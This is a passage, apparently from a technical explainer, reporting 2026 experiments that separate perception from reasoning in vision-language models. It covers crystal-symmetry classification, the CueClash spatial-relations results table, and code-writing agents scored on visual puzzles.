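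Two experiments with 2026 models are relevant to the dispute about the cause because they replace the picture with exact geometry in text. *Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models* (2026) asked three leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, to classify 210 crystal structures by their symmetry. Given images, the models misclassified 53 to 65 structures each. Given the geometry as text, each model corrected at least two-thirds of its errors, which suggests that it had misread the images. But each also made 10 to 24 new errors, which left 17 to 44 wrong answers in total, so reading the picture wasn't the only difficulty.

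*CueClash* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 600 questions about relations between objects in three-dimensional scenes, varying what the model received.

| Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Image | 85.7% |
| Image, with tools available | 86.3% |
| Image and exact pixel measurements | 86.5% |
| Pixel measurements without the image | 86.3% |
| Image and the thresholds that define the relations | 93.2% |
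| Positions on the ground, as text | 95.5% |
| Positions on the ground and numeric definitions | 99.0% |

Giving Opus 5.5 exact pixel measurements along with the image barely improved its answers, and it did just as well with the measurements alone. It was therefore already getting about as much from the image's two-dimensional layout as the measurements contain. Its errors came partly because it didn't have the experimenters' cutoffs between answers, and partly because it had to infer a three-dimensional scene from a flat image. On this test, the main problem doesn't seem to be that the encoder blurs shapes or that the language model fails to use them.

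Tools that measure or draw help more when the answer is in the flat picture, but models seldom used them in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini could crop and enlarge Vo and colleagues' pictures with code, but it did so for only 30% of the questions, and it answered 52% of those correctly. With these tools, its overall score rose from 23% to 25%.

By late 2026, agents that write their own programs had become very good at such pictures. *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave them 500 visual puzzles, had them write programs that produced a short video of each solution, and scored each solution from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.92, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 0.89. On the puzzles that mainly require finding and measuring things, all three scored between 0.93 and 0.96. In one puzzle, Fable's program measured three circles as 21, 39 and 57 pixels wide,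 calculated that the next should be 75, and searched the candidates for a circle of that width.

These scores are weak evidence about image encoders, because a program can read the pixels directly. Gemini's agent looked at the picture in only 10 of the 500 tasks. Luo and colleagues point out that the puzzles consist of flat colours and exact shapes drawn by code, which suits this approach. In a photograph with textured, partly hidden objects, a program would find few clean regions to measure, and the agent would probably have to rely on its encoder.
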